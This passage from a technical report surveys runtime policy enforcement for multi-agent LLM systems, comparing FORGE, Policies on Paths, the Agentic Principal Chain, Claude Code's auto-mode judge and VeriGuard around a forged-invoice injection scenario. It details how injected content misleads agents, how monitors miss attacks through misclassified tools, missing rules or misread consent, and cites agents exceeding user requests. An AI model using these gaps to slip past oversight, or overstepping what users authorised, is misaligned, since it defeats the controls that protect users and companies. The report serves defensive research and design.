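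One of the two policies comes from FIDES, an earlier information-flow system by Costa and colleagues. It blocks any consequential call once untrusted content is in the agent's context, and any disclosure of confidential content to a destination not cleared for it. The other, which Palumbo and colleagues call the provenance policy, checks the individual arguments of a call. It accepts a destination that appears in the user's request or in a trusted record, whatever else the agent has read. The user must also have requested that kind of effect, such as a deletion. The comparison also included a simpler defence, in which a language model uses the user's request to choose which tools the agent may use. In all the rows below, the agent received the user's request again after each batch of tool results.

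| Defence added | Tasks completed without attack | Tasks completed under attack | Attacks scored as successful | Attacks with an actual effect | Mean runtime |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 83.7% | 72.5% | 14.1% | 14.1% | 5.93 s |
| list of permitted tools | 73.4% | 69.5% | 3.1% | 3.1% | 6.40 s |
| FORGE with the FIDES policy | 33.2% | 34.4% | 0.6% | 0.3% | 10.18 s |
| FORGE with the provenance policy | 62.5% | 63.8% | 0.9% | 0.2% | 7.70 s |

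The last two rows support the case for endorsement. The agent completed nearly twice as many tasks under the provenance policy, and about as few attacks succeeded. The comparison is less informative about FIDES as a whole, because Palumbo and colleagues apparently tested only its rules. FIDES also hides some tool results from the model so that they don't taint its context.

The provenance policy still reduced ordinary usefulness by 21 percentage points compared with no enforcement. The list of permitted tools reduced it by about half as much and stopped most of the attacks, so a company with modest risks may reasonably prefer it. The agent also usually failed to finish a task after a refusal. It completed 36 of the 151 runs without an attack in which the provenance policy refused something.

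The two attack columns differ because AgentDojo counts some attacks as successful when the agent attempts the harmful calls, even if FORGE blocks them all. Ten of 4,745 attacks had an effect under the provenance policy. In all ten, the agent recommended an attacker's hotel in its final answer, which is text and never went through the monitor.

The provenance policy also needs a rule for each way a user can describe a target indirectly. For requests such as "delete the largest file", it had a rule that recomputes the target from the file listing. It had no rule for requests for the hotel with the best rating under a price limit, and in three runs without the repeated request, the agent booked the expensive hotel that the attacker wanted.

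### FORGE with several agents

AgentDojo has a single agent, so Palumbo and colleagues used MALADE for a test with several. In MALADE, five specialised agents examine whether a class of drugs affects a health outcome. One agent hands questions to another, which may query the US drug regulator's label database. The policy allowed a query only if the user had the right role and a supervisor's approval appeared in the history of that agent session, so an approval from an earlier handover didn't count.

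The agents, running on GPT-4.1, answered three questions five times each. Without enforcement, they made 40 unapproved queries across the 15 trials. With enforcement, none went through. All 15 answers were correct in both conditions. Enforcement raised mean runtime from 59.4 to 67.3 seconds and mean cost from 5.9 to 7.1 cents, because agents attempted a query, were refused, obtained approval and tried again.

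MALADE shows that a monitor can tie an approval to one handover, which a simple "approved" flag would not do. It is weak evidence about attacks because it involved no attacker. The refusal message also told the agent to keep calling the approval tool until it succeeded, so the approval was largely a formality.

In another example, one person has four agents, each handling a different relationship, such as the one with a manager or a client. FORGE checks both the questions the agents send each other and the answers. When the manager's agent asked whether the person was free, the private agent's first answer mentioned doctor's appointments. A rule that calls a language model blocked that answer, and the second gave only times. Palumbo and colleagues report no measurements for this example. They acknowledge that such a rule can miss a cleverly worded disclosure and that they don't know its error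 rate under attack.

### When the guarantee holds

FORGE formally guarantees that an action never runs if the policy derives a denial for it. This guarantee assumes that the monitor intercepts every relevant action before it takes effect, and that the facts correctly describe the events, their dependencies, the actions and the identities.

The first assumption is Anderson's requirement that the check is always invoked. FORGE wraps the tool calls of several agent frameworks, including LangChain, and two common libraries for web requests. Code that opens a raw network connection bypasses these wrappers.

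The second assumption is harder to confirm. Someone has to mark the mailbox as an untrusted source. If a list passes through a shared folder, the graph also needs an edge from the write to the read, or the taint stops at the folder. *Ghost in the Agent* (2026) presents NeuroTaint, a tool that keeps such histories across storage and infers which sources influenced an action. On a benchmark of 400 scenarios that its developers built, 92.1% of the influences it reported were real. It found 93.5% of all real influences, so a policy that relied on its inferences alone would have missed about one in fifteen. Its combined score on the two measures was 0.928, against 0.522 for a baseline modelled on FIDES. FORGE avoids the need for inference by connecting a model's output to its entire input, but this causes label creep.

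Even if FORGE intercepts every action and has every fact right, it can only enforce the policy it is given. Palumbo and colleagues had a language model translate an airline's customer rules into Datalog five times. Each translation agreed with a model acting as judge on every recorded decision. When FORGE enforced the translations on three new tasks, with five trials each, the success rate ranged from 67% to 100%, while a handwritten policy reached 100%. Most failures came from translations that added conditions for cancelling a booking, such as a recognised reason, which the airline required only for travel insurance claims. The recorded runs included no cancellation that should have been allowed, so even a rule that refused all cancellations would have agreed with the judge.

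### Policies on paths

Kaptein, Khan and Podstavnychy (2026), in *Runtime Governance for AI Agents*, a conceptual paper from March with the subtitle "Policies on Paths", make the whole course of a run the object of policy. A path is a sequence of steps, and each step has a type, an input and an output. There are three types: a call to a language model, a call to a tool, and a delegation, which starts a path of its own. A policy is a function

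π(A, Pᵢ, s\*, Σ) → [0, 1]

where A is the agent's identity, Pᵢ the path so far, s\* the proposed next step and Σ a state that the company shares across all its agents. The result is the probability that the step violates the policy. A conventional permission is the special case in which the function uses only A and the type of s\*. An instruction in a prompt isn't a policy in this sense at all, since it evaluates no step.

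The shared state matters for rules that concern more than one agent. Kaptein and colleagues give the example of a bank that must keep its advisory and trading sides apart. If the advisory agent has read about a pending deal and then delegates a task to the trading agent, each may be acting within its permissions, and the violation is visible only in a record of both agents' actions.

If several policies apply, a formula combines their results:

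v = 1 − (1 − π₁)(1 − π₂)…(1 − πₙ)

Suppose P wants to send a file to B after reading data of sensitivity 2 on a scale up to 4. One of the paper's example policies returns 2/4, or 0.5. Another returns a value that grows with the length of the run, which is 0.2 after 20 of 100 permitted steps. Together they give 1 − (1 − 0.5) × (1 − 0.2) = 0.6. The company sets thresholds above which the system pauses the step or blocks it, and it tries to keep the expected number of violations across all agents within a budget.

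FORGE's definition differs in several respects.

| | Policies on Paths | FORGE |
|---|---|---|
| Record of the past | a sequence of steps for each agent, plus shared state | one graph of events across agents |
| Result of a policy | a number from 0 to 1 | a derived permission or denial |
| Several policies | combined score and thresholds | any denial prevails |
| Delegation | a step with its own path; what returns from it is an open question | edges carry taint through each message |

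The graph suits the forged invoice better because P's path contains O's brief but not R's visit to the mailbox, so the taint has to travel from R's path to O's and on to P's. Kaptein and colleagues propose returning at least the highest sensitivity level and any information-barrier tags from a delegated path, but they don't settle what else to return. To save time, they also suggest compressing each path into a few values, such as the highest sensitivity so far and whether an approval has occurred. A policy that uses only this summary can't distinguish an approval of this payment from one of something else. FORGE can make that distinction, as in MALADE, but only if the policy's author writes the rule that way. In FORGE's airline policy, a customer's "yes" anywhere in the relevant conversation counted as consent to any booking.

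The numerical result is more useful when a check is uncertain, because it can preserve a classifier's 60% suspicion. FORGE has to turn that suspicion into true or false, though Palumbo and colleagues name probabilities as a possible extension. But the combined score is a probability only if the individual results are accurate and the violations are independent, which is unlikely for two policies about the same data. Adding policies can also push the combined score over the threshold even when no single policy gives the step a high score.

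Kaptein and colleagues report no experiments. All three worked at Kyvvu when they wrote the paper, and their reference implementation is Kyvvu's product. They say the product's scores indicate severity for now, because nobody has yet compared them with actual violation rates.

### Prohibited combinations

A company can also list the kinds of action that must not occur together, without using a graph. Muruaga (2026) calls this composition closure in *Bounded Agents*. It is one of several checks in the Agentic Principal Chain (APC), a design published in August that also narrows authority at each hop and compares actions with a declared task.

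Every tool belongs to an action type, such as "read", "write" or "send externally". The policy lists prohibited pairs of types. The decision point records the types that any agent in the session has already used, and it denies a proposed action whose type would complete a prohibited pair. The order within a pair does not matter. If "read" and "send externally" form a prohibited pair, then once R has read a file, P cannot email outsiders for the rest of the session.

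An attacker can avoid a prohibited pair of actions by using intermediate steps. For example, an agent might read a file, write the contents to a shared document and then send that document to a colleague's account. APC therefore also has ordered tuples, which in this case would be (read, write, send internally). It denies an action that would complete the sequence, even if other actions came in between.

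Muruaga proves a soundness theorem for the pairs, assuming that each prohibited outcome requires a particular pair of action types to occur together. If X contains at least one such pair for every prohibited outcome, no sequence of permitted actions can produce any of them, because some action would have to complete a pair in X, and the check would have denied that action.

According to the paper's abstract, the set of restrictions must be complete and the system must admit actions one at a time. The second condition is necessary because otherwise two simultaneous requests could each pass before the system records the other. The body adds that the set must stay fixed during the session. The theorem is correct but modest, because nearly all the difficulty lies in making the set complete.

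The restrictions are also coarse. In the invoice run, prohibiting the pair "read external mail" and "pay" would block every payment, like the first taint policy. APC lets the user's declared task lift the prohibition if the task explicitly authorises both types. A task of settling invoices authorises both, so the pair would then offer no protection against the forged invoice. Prohibiting the pair "edit supplier register" and "pay" would be more useful, because paying invoices doesn't require editing the register and the prohibition would close the loophole in the endorsement rule above.

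### How Muruaga tested the Agentic Principal Chain

The evaluation comprises 3,154 instances of very different kinds.

| Part | Instances | What ran |
|---|---|---|
| Delegation chains | 99 | Muruaga's own scenarios with 2 to 8 hops |
| InjecAgent | 1,054 | fixed attack calls, without a live model |
| Agent Security Bench | 400 | fixed attack tools, without a live model |
| AgentDojo, usefulness | 949 | live agent with Claude Sonnet 4.6 |
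| AgentDojo, inserted attacks | 609 | live agent with Claude Haiku 4.5 |
| Adaptive attacks | 43 | variants of 23 attacks that Muruaga designed |

The total overstates the breadth somewhat, because the two AgentDojo parts draw on the same tasks.

Most tests of prompt injection depend on whether the model follows the attacker's instructions. Muruaga removed this factor by inserting the benchmark's attack call directly into the run after the agent's first legitimate tool call, as if an attacker already controlled the model. Muruaga ran each of the 609 combinations of task and attack once with APC and once without.

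Without APC, 75% of the attempts to send out data or money succeeded in the banking tasks, 90% in both the office and the travel tasks, and 100% in the messaging tasks. Some inserted calls failed even without APC, for instance because the agent hadn't yet fetched the data. With APC, none succeeded. In the office tasks, the approval and task checks also blocked these calls, so the result there can't be attributed to composition closure alone.

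InjecAgent isolates the effect of the pairs better. For each case, Muruaga checked whether APC would block the attacker's tool given the actions before it. APC blocked all 544 cases of data theft, but 39.9% of them succeeded after Muruaga removed one pair from the list.

The undefended attack success rates here are much higher than in FORGE's AgentDojo test, where at most a quarter of attacks succeeded, because in that test the attack first had to mislead the model. The inserted calls are a harder test of the check, but they don't cover an attacker who adapts to refusals or spreads the attack over many steps.

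To measure usefulness, Muruaga ran the 949 combinations three times. The share of completed tasks fell by 13.9 percentage points when APC refused every action that needed a person's approval, and by 8.6 points when the test simulated that approval. For the banking tasks, which are closest to the invoice run, the share fell from 68.8% to 50.0% with refusal and to 58.8% with simulated approval.

The check took 0.05 milliseconds at the median and 0.24 at the 99th percentile on an otherwise idle laptop. With other programs running, the 99th percentile rose to between 0.35 and 0.43 milliseconds. These times exclude the network, the model and writing the log to storage, so checks would take longer at a company with a central decision point.

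Muruaga's comparison with Progent, a system that restricts tool calls through handwritten policies, raises some doubt about how much composition closure adds on this benchmark. Neither system let an attack through in the areas available for comparison, and Progent preserved slightly more usefulness. Muruaga did not publish the Progent runs.

### What a list of combinations can't cover

The payment to the forged account passes composition closure because an honest payment consists of the same types of action in the same order. The two payments differ only in one argument, the account number, and Muruaga explicitly leaves argument checking to other mechanisms. The theorem also does not cover actions that are harmful on their own. Of InjecAgent's 510 cases of direct harm, such as a single damaging call within the agent's permissions, 60.4% still succeeded.

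A policy author can also forget a combination. In the AgentDojo test, four deletions went through because the list lacked the pair "read" and "delete". If an outcome can come about in two unrelated ways, the author has to think of both to prevent it.

Tools can also be misclassified. Agent Security Bench contains two types of attack tool for exporting data, which the test setup classified as "write" instead of "send externally". All 60 attacks that got past APC in that benchmark used these tools. A finer classification makes such mistakes less harmful but gives the policy author more combinations to consider.

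Finally, APC keeps its history for only one session. If R reads the price list in one session and P sends it out in the next, no pair is complete, and APC permits both actions by design. The company could keep the history across sessions, but then reading a confidential file once would block outside email indefinitely, unless someone decided when to delete the record.

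## Judging whether a delegated task fits the user's request

When one agent hands a task to another, the message is mostly ordinary language. A rule can check the fields around that text, such as the sender, recipient and amount, but not whether the text still matches what the user wanted.

### How a request changes on its way down

Suppose the user gives O a single invoice and writes "settle this invoice". The invoice contains the forged line about new bank details. R summarises it as "1,900 euros due to a registered supplier, whose bank details have changed". O combines the user's request with R's summary and sends this handover to P:

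```
from:         O
to:           P
on_behalf_of: user
supplier:     registered
amount_eur:   1900
valid_until:  18:00
task:         "Update the supplier's bank details and pay"
```

Every field is valid. O may delegate to P, the supplier is in the register, the amount is below 5,000 euros and the deadline matches the user's. But the user never asked for a change to the register. If P can edit the register, the forged account becomes the registered one, and comparing the two later will show no difference.

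The software can judge a delegated task only by the sentence describing it. *SemaClaw* (2026), which presents a system of personal agents, notes that such handovers depend on how well the orchestrator words the task, because there is no typed contract (a fixed format that a program can check). Surapani and colleagues call the resulting action "authenticated but semantically detached" from what the user authorised.

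Requests also change when there is no attacker. *Lost in Delegation* (Stojanovska, Kirsten et al., 2026) tested four models on looking up facts, such as the release years of five books. In one setup, a single agent searched the web itself, and in the other, an orchestrator without web access had to delegate each item to a second agent running the same model. Average accuracy was 77% in both setups for facts from before the models' training data ended. For newer facts, it was 75% for the single agent and 66% with delegation. GPT-5 had the largest drop, from 89% to 35% on recent economic growth figures.

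One cause was that orchestrators added their own details, which were often wrong for recent facts. When asked about a book called *The Calamity Club*, the orchestrator requested the release year of a film. Information was also lost when agents reported back. One agent could not open a World Bank page and did not report this, so the orchestrator kept sending requests that failed for the same reason. Telling agents to report such failures helped only a little.

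These were factual questions with one handover each, so the results don't show how often an orchestrator would turn a payment into a change of bank details. But they suggest that the risk is greatest for things the model did not learn in training, such as a company's invoices.

Longer chains give a request more chances to change. *Emergent Risks in Generative Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) reports that the meaning drifted when a series of agents turned product reports into advertisements, and suggests that this happened because the later agents had no access to the original report. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) offers a simple model of the effect. If each handover loses a share ε of the user's intent, the share lost after k handovers is

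1 − (1 − ε)ᵏ

If each handover loses 3% of what remains, the total loss is 14.1% after five handovers and 26.3% after ten. The 3% is an assumption, and real losses are unlikely to be so even. Ten slightly vague summaries would do less damage than nine harmless ones and one that adds "update the bank details".

A check should compare each brief with the user's own words, because comparing it with the previous brief can miss a change made earlier.

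### An intent specification declared before the run

The Agentic Principal Chain (APC), whose prohibited combinations of actions appeared in the previous section, also includes an intent specification. The person who starts the session declares it before any agent begins work. It contains a description of the task, the permitted resources, the permitted sequences of actions, and negative constraints, which name resources that stay off limits whatever else the agent may do. It can also state which resources each type of action may touch. For the invoice, it might look like this, with invented values:

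```
objective:            "Settle this invoice"
permitted resources:  invoices/*, supplier_register/*, payments/*
permitted actions:    read, pay
prohibited resources: payroll/*
action map:           read -> invoices/*, supplier_register/*
                      pay  -> payments/*
```

O's brief still reaches P, but when P tries to edit the register, APC blocks the attempt because "edit" is not a permitted action. APC checks P's action against the specification, not the brief, so O's wording makes no difference. The specification can only narrow an agent's existing permissions. An operator who doesn't yet trust the specification can have APC log violations instead of blocking them.

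Muruaga measured the effect in the AgentDojo test that inserted attack calls directly into the run. The success rate of destructive actions fell from 38.6% to 4.0%, and that of manipulation, such as creating false calendar entries, fell from 90.5% to 12.1%. The results varied considerably by task:

| Attack | Area | Success without APC | Success with APC |
|---|---|---|---|
| deleting files or emails | office | 48.8% | 5.0% |
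| creating calendar entries | office | 97.5% | 30.0% |
| changing scheduled payments | banking | 87.5% | 12.5% |
| making reservations or calendar entries | travel | 86.7% | 0.0% |

Eighteen attacks still succeeded. Four were the deletions that got through because of a missing prohibited pair. The other 14 were manipulations, 12 involving calendar entries and two changing scheduled payments. APC classified these calls as "write", and the user's task also required a "write" action, so the attacks fitted the specification. The travel tasks had no such overlap, and every manipulation in them failed.

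Muruaga does not regard either cause as a core limitation. That seems right for the missing pair, which a policy author can add, but it is less convincing for the overlap. A finer classification could separate calendar entries from document edits, but it could not separate a payment to the supplier from a payment to a forger.

Somebody also has to turn the user's sentence into a specification. In Muruaga's test, each area of work needed its own keywords for interpreting the tasks. Surapani and colleagues describe PAuth, a system that derives permissions from the user's text, and warn that an ambiguous or manipulated request could produce broader permissions than intended. Writing a specification therefore still requires interpreting language, but this happens at the start of the run, before any agent has read the invoice.

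### A model that judges the handover

A second language model can compare the brief with the request directly. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes such a judge in Claude Code, the company's programming agent, where "auto mode" replaces most requests for the user's approval. Fixed rules allow harmless actions, such as reading files, and edits inside the project folder. The judge reviews most other actions, including starting a sub-agent.

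The judge receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. It does not receive the agent's explanations, which might make a bad decision look reasonable, or the tool results, which might contain injected instructions. Anthropic also tried leaving out the user's messages. That version missed the fewest dangerous actions, but it blocked actions that users had plainly asked for.

When an agent delegates a task, the judge checks the task before the sub-agent starts and can deny it. The timing matters because the sub-agent receives the orchestrator's brief in place of a user message, so its tasks "look fully authorized" to any judge that checks its actions later. In the invoice run, only the check between O and P includes both "settle this invoice" and "update the supplier's bank details and pay". If that check allows the brief, a judge checking P's actions would find the change of bank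 details in what looks like the user's own request.

The judge runs again when the sub-agent returns its result, because the sub-agent may have read something that misled it. It then reviews everything the sub-agent did. If the judge finds a problem, the software adds a warning to the result but still delivers it. A warning may be enough for a research task. For P, the warning would come after the bank had accepted the transfer, so the company would have to rely on the judge's check of the payment call itself.

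The judge works in two stages. A fast filter answers yes or no and blocks when in doubt. If it flags an action, the model considers the same information again and reasons before it answers. Anthropic published these error rates:

| Test set | Size | Error | Fast filter alone | Both stages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ordinary tool calls by Anthropic staff | 10,000 | harmless action blocked | 8.5% | 0.4% |
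| real actions that went beyond the request | 52 | dangerous action allowed | 6.6% | 17% |
| generated attempts to send out data | 1,000 | dangerous action allowed | 1.8% | 5.7% |

The second stage removes most of the needless interruptions but lets more dangerous actions through. The 17% figure is the most relevant to delegation because it concerns agents that exceeded what the user had asked for. But it comes from only 52 actions, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 10% to 30%. Anthropic gives no separate error rates for handovers.

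In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the judge detected the danger but wrongly treated something the user had said as consent. For example, "clean up the PR" (a proposed set of code changes) does not authorise an agent to overwrite the project's history. A judge could likewise treat "settle this invoice" as consent to whatever the payment appears to require, including using new bank details.

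Ji, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Permission Gate*, independently tested auto mode on 128 requests that deliberately left the permitted scope or the level of risk unclear. The agent attempted 253 actions that changed something, and auto mode missed 81.0% of the dangerous ones, partly because 36.8% of the 253 were edits to project files, which never reach the judge. Among the 160 actions that did reach it, the judge still missed 70.3% of the dangerous ones and blocked 31.9% of the harmless ones.

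Ji and colleagues point out that their requests differ from ordinary use, so their figures don't contradict Anthropic's. For delegation, though, the unclear cases matter most, because even a crude judge can catch a brief like "steal the money". A brief to "update the bank details and pay" is harder to judge because it could be exactly what an honest supplier's invoice requires.

The judge has changed since that test in April. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), published in August, reports that the judge blocked 89% of the dangerous commands in a study where human testers rejected only 13.6%. Those commands were clearly dangerous, so the study is a poor guide to how the judge handles ambiguous briefs. Deliberate attacks can also mislead the judge, though its miss rate in tests by the safety company Apollo Research fell from 12% to 7% after Anthropic improved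 it.

Anthropic also commissioned a prompt injection test, in which none of 720 attempts succeeded against three of its models in auto mode. This adds little evidence about the judge, because only 0.09% of attempts succeeded against Anthropic's latest models without it. Willison (2026), a software developer who writes about agent security, would like more independent confirmation.

### A verified function with inputs from a model

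Miculicich, Parmar and colleagues (2025), in *VeriGuard*, try to get the predictability of a rule without writing the rule by hand. A user describes a security requirement in ordinary language, and a model turns it into a policy function, a short program that allows or denies an action. VeriGuard prepares the function as follows:

1. A model writes the function, a list of the inputs it needs, and formal constraints on its behaviour.
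2. Another step looks for ambiguities in the requirement and asks the user about them. If no user is available, it chooses the most plausible reading.
3. The system generates test cases and has the model correct the function until it passes them or reaches a limit on attempts.
4. A program verifier tries to prove that the function satisfies the constraints. If it fails, the model uses the error to revise the function or the constraints.

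The proof has the form {C₁} p {C₂}. If condition C₁ holds before program p runs, then p finishes and condition C₂ holds afterwards. For the invoice, the function could be:

```
def may_proceed(changes_register, payee_registered, total_eur):
    if changes_register:
        return False
    if not payee_registered:
        return False
    return total_eur <= 5000
```

The verifier can prove that the function always returns False when `changes_register` is true. But during the run, another model reads the agent's messages and fills in the function's inputs. It would probably set `changes_register` to true for "update the supplier's bank details and pay". If O had written "process the invoice using the supplier's new details", the model might set it to false, and the function would allow the handover. The proof would still be correct, because it doesn't cover whether the inputs are true.

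A company can reduce this risk by taking some inputs, such as the total already paid and the list of registered suppliers, from its own records instead of from a language model. Miculicich and colleagues use a language model for all the inputs because an agent's data may be unstructured and fixed code would make the system less flexible.

They compared VeriGuard with a plain judge, a model that received the same information and decided directly whether the action complied with the policy. The test used Agent Security Bench, a set of attacks on agents in ten different settings. Between 50% and 64% of attacks succeeded without a defence, depending on the model that ran the agent, and none succeeded with either defence. The agents completed more of their tasks with VeriGuard:

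| Model running the agent | Tasks completed with the plain judge | Tasks completed with VeriGuard |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 40.2% | 63.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 51.5% | 67.3% |
| GPT-4.1 | 44.6% | 57.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 68.3% | 85.1% |

Much of this advantage may come from how VeriGuard responds to a violation rather than from the verified function. For the results in the table, VeriGuard stopped the offending tool call and asked the agent for a new plan. When it simply blocked the offending action, the agent with Gemini 2.5 Flash completed 38.1% of its tasks, slightly fewer than with the plain judge.

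These results also don't clearly show a benefit from the formal proof. When Miculicich and colleagues added the components one at a time, successful attacks fell to zero before they added the verification step. A proof might still prevent failures that the benchmark doesn't contain. In a separate test on rules for web tasks, using GPT-4o, VeriGuard was correct in 95.1% of cases, compared with 98.4% for AGrail, which uses a model to check actions against a growing collection of policies.

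Miculicich and colleagues acknowledge that a model can also get the formal constraints wrong, so the user has to check that the constraints match what they meant. The same problem arose when a model translated an airline's rules into Datalog. None of VeriGuard's tests measured handovers between agents.

### What rules and judges get wrong

Nobody has yet compared the three methods on the same handovers. Their designs suggest how they would treat three possible briefs from O to P:

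| O's brief | Intent specification | Model judge | VeriGuard's function |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Update the supplier's bank details and pay" | refuses the edit to the register | should deny it, but may mistake the request for consent | denies it if the model fills in the inputs correctly |
| "Pay 1,900 euros to this account", with the forged number | allows the payment | probably allows it, having neither the invoice nor the register | denies it only if the policy compares the account with the register |
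| "Pay the invoice and email the supplier a confirmation" | refuses the email because nobody listed it | may accept it as part of settling an invoice | depends on whether the policy mentions emails |

The forged account is the hardest case for the judge. Anthropic withholds tool results from the judge to protect it from injected instructions, and accepts that the judge then can't tell where a value came from. A simple check of the account against the supplier register solves this case without requiring an understanding of language.

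Surapani and colleagues want fixed rules outside the model to determine the final decision, because no model is certain to comply, whether it is the agent's own model or a judge. A company can test a fixed rule before using it and explain afterwards why the rule blocked a payment.

A predictable rule can still be wrong every time, as the intent specification above would be if it allowed every payment to a forged account. Once the company notices, it can close that gap permanently by adding the comparison with the register. A judge is harder to correct. Anthropic tried changing its judge's instructions to stop it from misreading consent, but the drawbacks of every version it tried outweighed the benefits.

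The case for a judge is that no list can anticipate everything a brief might say. For example, O could tell P to pay an invoice that the user had called disputed an hour earlier. The supplier, account and amount would all be correct, and a specification written before the dispute would allow the payment. A judge with access to the user's messages could flag it. Surapani and colleagues accept that existing cloud permission systems don't solve this part of the problem, because those systems check whether an agent may use a service but not whether a particular call belongs to the user's task.

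### Combining the two

Rules and a judge can work together if neither can permit what the other refuses. In auto mode, Claude Code applies the user's permission rules before it consults the judge. It sets aside rules that would let almost any command skip the judge, such as permission to run any Python program. It also has "hard denies", which are categories of action that the judge must not approve even if the user asks, such as sending secrets to an outside service. The judge still has to recognise that an action belongs to one of these categories, so a hard deny is less certain than a rule that compares two account numbers.

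For the invoice run, a company could arrange the checks like this:

1. O's host attaches the user's original messages to the brief, and every later host passes them on unchanged.
2. Fixed rules refuse edits to the register, payments above the limit, and any account that differs from the registered one.
3. A judge compares the brief with the user's messages. It can refuse a brief that the rules allow, but it can't approve one that they refuse.

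Even if the judge mistakes "settle this invoice" for consent to new bank details, the forged payment can't go through, because the rules have already blocked it. The judge's errors matter only in cases the rules don't cover, such as the disputed invoice.

Adding a second judge would probably help less than the comparison with the register, which is valuable because it uses information that the brief's author did not supply. Two models that read the same misleading brief may well make the same mistake, so the company can't multiply their miss rates to get the combined rate.

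Each layer also adds wrong refusals. At Anthropic's rate of 0.4% per action, a run with 100 harmless actions has about a one in three chance of at least one wrong refusal, if the errors are independent. That is tolerable when the agent can try another way, as Claude Code usually does. At the 31.9% that Ji and colleagues found for ambiguous requests, even a run with five harmless actions would have about an 85% chance of at least one. A company that wants a judge on every handover therefore has a reason to ask users for specific requests, for instance ones that name the invoice and state that the bank details must not change.

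## The possible verdicts, from allow and deny to changing the request

If a check can only allow or refuse a handover, neither verdict works well when just one part of the handover is wrong. O might send P a brief that names the right supplier and amount but attach a payroll file that P doesn't need. Refusing the brief delays the payment, and allowing it exposes the file. Designers have therefore added other verdicts, such as removing the file and letting the rest through.

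### Three vocabularies

Microsoft's Agent Control Specification (ACS), the Strands Agents framework and Tallam's architecture each have their own list of verdicts.

| Effect on the request | Microsoft's ACS | Strands Agents | Tallam |
|---|---|---|---|
| goes ahead unchanged | allow | proceed | no separate primitive |
| raises a warning | warn | none | none |
| refused | deny | deny | a pause without end |
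| cancelled, with advice for another attempt | none | guide | none |
| waits for someone else's decision | escalate | confirm | escalate |
| goes ahead with changed content | redaction, or "transform" | transform | modify |
| goes ahead with less authority | none | none | narrow |
| waits for a condition | none | none | pause, defer |
| earlier steps undone | none | none | rollback |

Some of these verdicts differ only in name, such as allow and proceed. ACS originally listed redactions as "effects" that the host applied along with a verdict. The version in Microsoft's governance toolkit drops the effects and has a fifth verdict, transform. Confirm and escalate are similar, but confirm refers the decision to a person for approval, whereas Tallam's escalate can also refer it to a more authorised agent, and the answer to an escalation can be any of the six primitives.

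Other verdicts differ in more than name. Tallam's "narrow" reduces the agent's authority but leaves the request unchanged, while "modify" changes only the request. "Pause" and "defer" both wait for a condition, but a pause that times out lets the agent resume, while a deferral that misses its deadline leads to a new decision. If P's transfer is waiting for a supplier check, "pause" could let the payment go out before the check finishes, so the company should use "defer".

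Tallam argues, without a formal proof, that the six primitives cover every decision such a system needs. The list seems incomplete because none of the six gives the agent a reason for a refusal or advice on what to correct, as guide does.

It also mixes verdicts on proposed actions with responses to actions already under way. *Harnessing Embodied Agents* (Qin, Luan and colleagues, 2026), a design for robots, separates the two. Before an action starts, a check returns allow, modify, deny or escalate, and only allowed or modified actions reach the robot. While the action runs, the system can continue, pause, stop or roll it back, or hand over control. In the paper's simulations, robots carried on unsafely after conditions changed 100% of the time without monitoring during execution, and 22.2% of the time with it. Such monitoring is less useful for a bank transfer, because there is little to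 pause once the bank has accepted it.

This report uses "modify" for changing values in a request, such as an amount or an attachment, and "transform" for replacing it with a different request, such as turning an order to pay into a question to the supplier. The published systems use these words differently. Strands Agents' "transform" edits values in place, and its example removes US social security numbers from emails, which is a modification in this report's sense. Microsoft's "transform" gives the host a substitute value, such as redacted output. Tallam's "modify" covers changes to anything from one argument to a whole plan.

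### What a monitor can enforce by halting a run

Verdicts beyond allow and deny are useful only if they achieve something that a plain refusal can't. Computer scientists studied this question long before language-model agents existed. Schneider's *Enforceable Security Policies* (2000) analysed monitors that watch a program step by step and end it when the next step would break the policy. Reference monitors and firewalls are examples.

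Such a monitor knows what the program has done, but not what it will do next or would have done in other circumstances. Schneider showed that it can therefore enforce only safety properties, which are rules that some bad thing never happens. If G is the set of permitted runs, G is a safety property when every forbidden run σ has a finite beginning that no continuation τ can repair:

σ ∉ G ⇒ there is an i such that, for every τ, σ[..i] followed by τ ∉ G

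Here σ[..i] means the first i steps of σ. Schneider's example is a rule against sending messages after reading a file. The monitor needs two states, "no file read" and "file read". The second state has no transition for a send, so the monitor ends the program if it tries to send a message after reading a file.

The 5,000 euro limit is also a safety property. Once P has paid 6,000 euros, no later step can make the run acceptable, and the monitor can halt P before the payment that would exceed the limit. "P pays every invoice on the list" is not a safety property, because P can still pay an outstanding invoice later in the run. There is therefore no right moment to halt P, and halting it would leave the supplier unpaid.

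Rules about information flow are outside the class for another reason. P's message reveals a confidential price to B if P would have written something else at a different price, and a monitor can't determine that from a single run. It can only enforce a stricter rule that implies the intended one, as FORGE's taint rules do when they block everything that a tainted source may have influenced.

There are even some safety properties that a monitor cannot enforce. One is "no supplier waits more than ten days", because the violation happens without any action by P. *More Enforceable Security Policies* (Bauer, Ligatti and Walker) points out that a monitor cannot stop the passage of time. It can enforce "no payments after 18:00" by refusing late payments.

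### Monitors that suppress and insert actions

A monitor can also edit a run instead of ending it. Ligatti, Bauer and Walker (2003) compare four kinds of monitor in *Edit Automata*. A truncation automaton can only end the run, as in Schneider's analysis. A suppression automaton can also drop individual actions, an insertion automaton can add actions of its own, and an edit automaton can do both.

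They judge all four by two requirements:

- Soundness means that everything the monitor lets out obeys the policy.
- Transparency means that a run which already obeys the policy keeps its meaning.

Soundness alone is easy to achieve, since a monitor that blocks everything is sound for any policy that permits doing nothing. Ligatti and colleagues call soundness without transparency conservative enforcement, and they define two stronger forms. Precise enforcement passes a valid run through unchanged, step by step. Effective enforcement only requires the output of a valid run to be equivalent to it, so two independent actions could appear in a different order, for example.

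Suppose the company has two rules for P. P's payments must total no more than 5,000 euros, and if P pays during a run, O must receive a report of the payments before the run ends. The automaton below stores the sum s that P has paid and whether O has an up-to-date report. The host sends "stop" at the end of every run.

| P's next action | Condition | What the automaton lets out | What it remembers |
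|---|---|---|---|
| pay n | s + n is at most 5,000 | pay n | s becomes s + n, report missing |
| pay n | s + n is above 5,000 | nothing | no change |
| report | none | report | report up to date |
| stop | no report missing | stop | run over |
| stop | report missing | report, then stop | run over |

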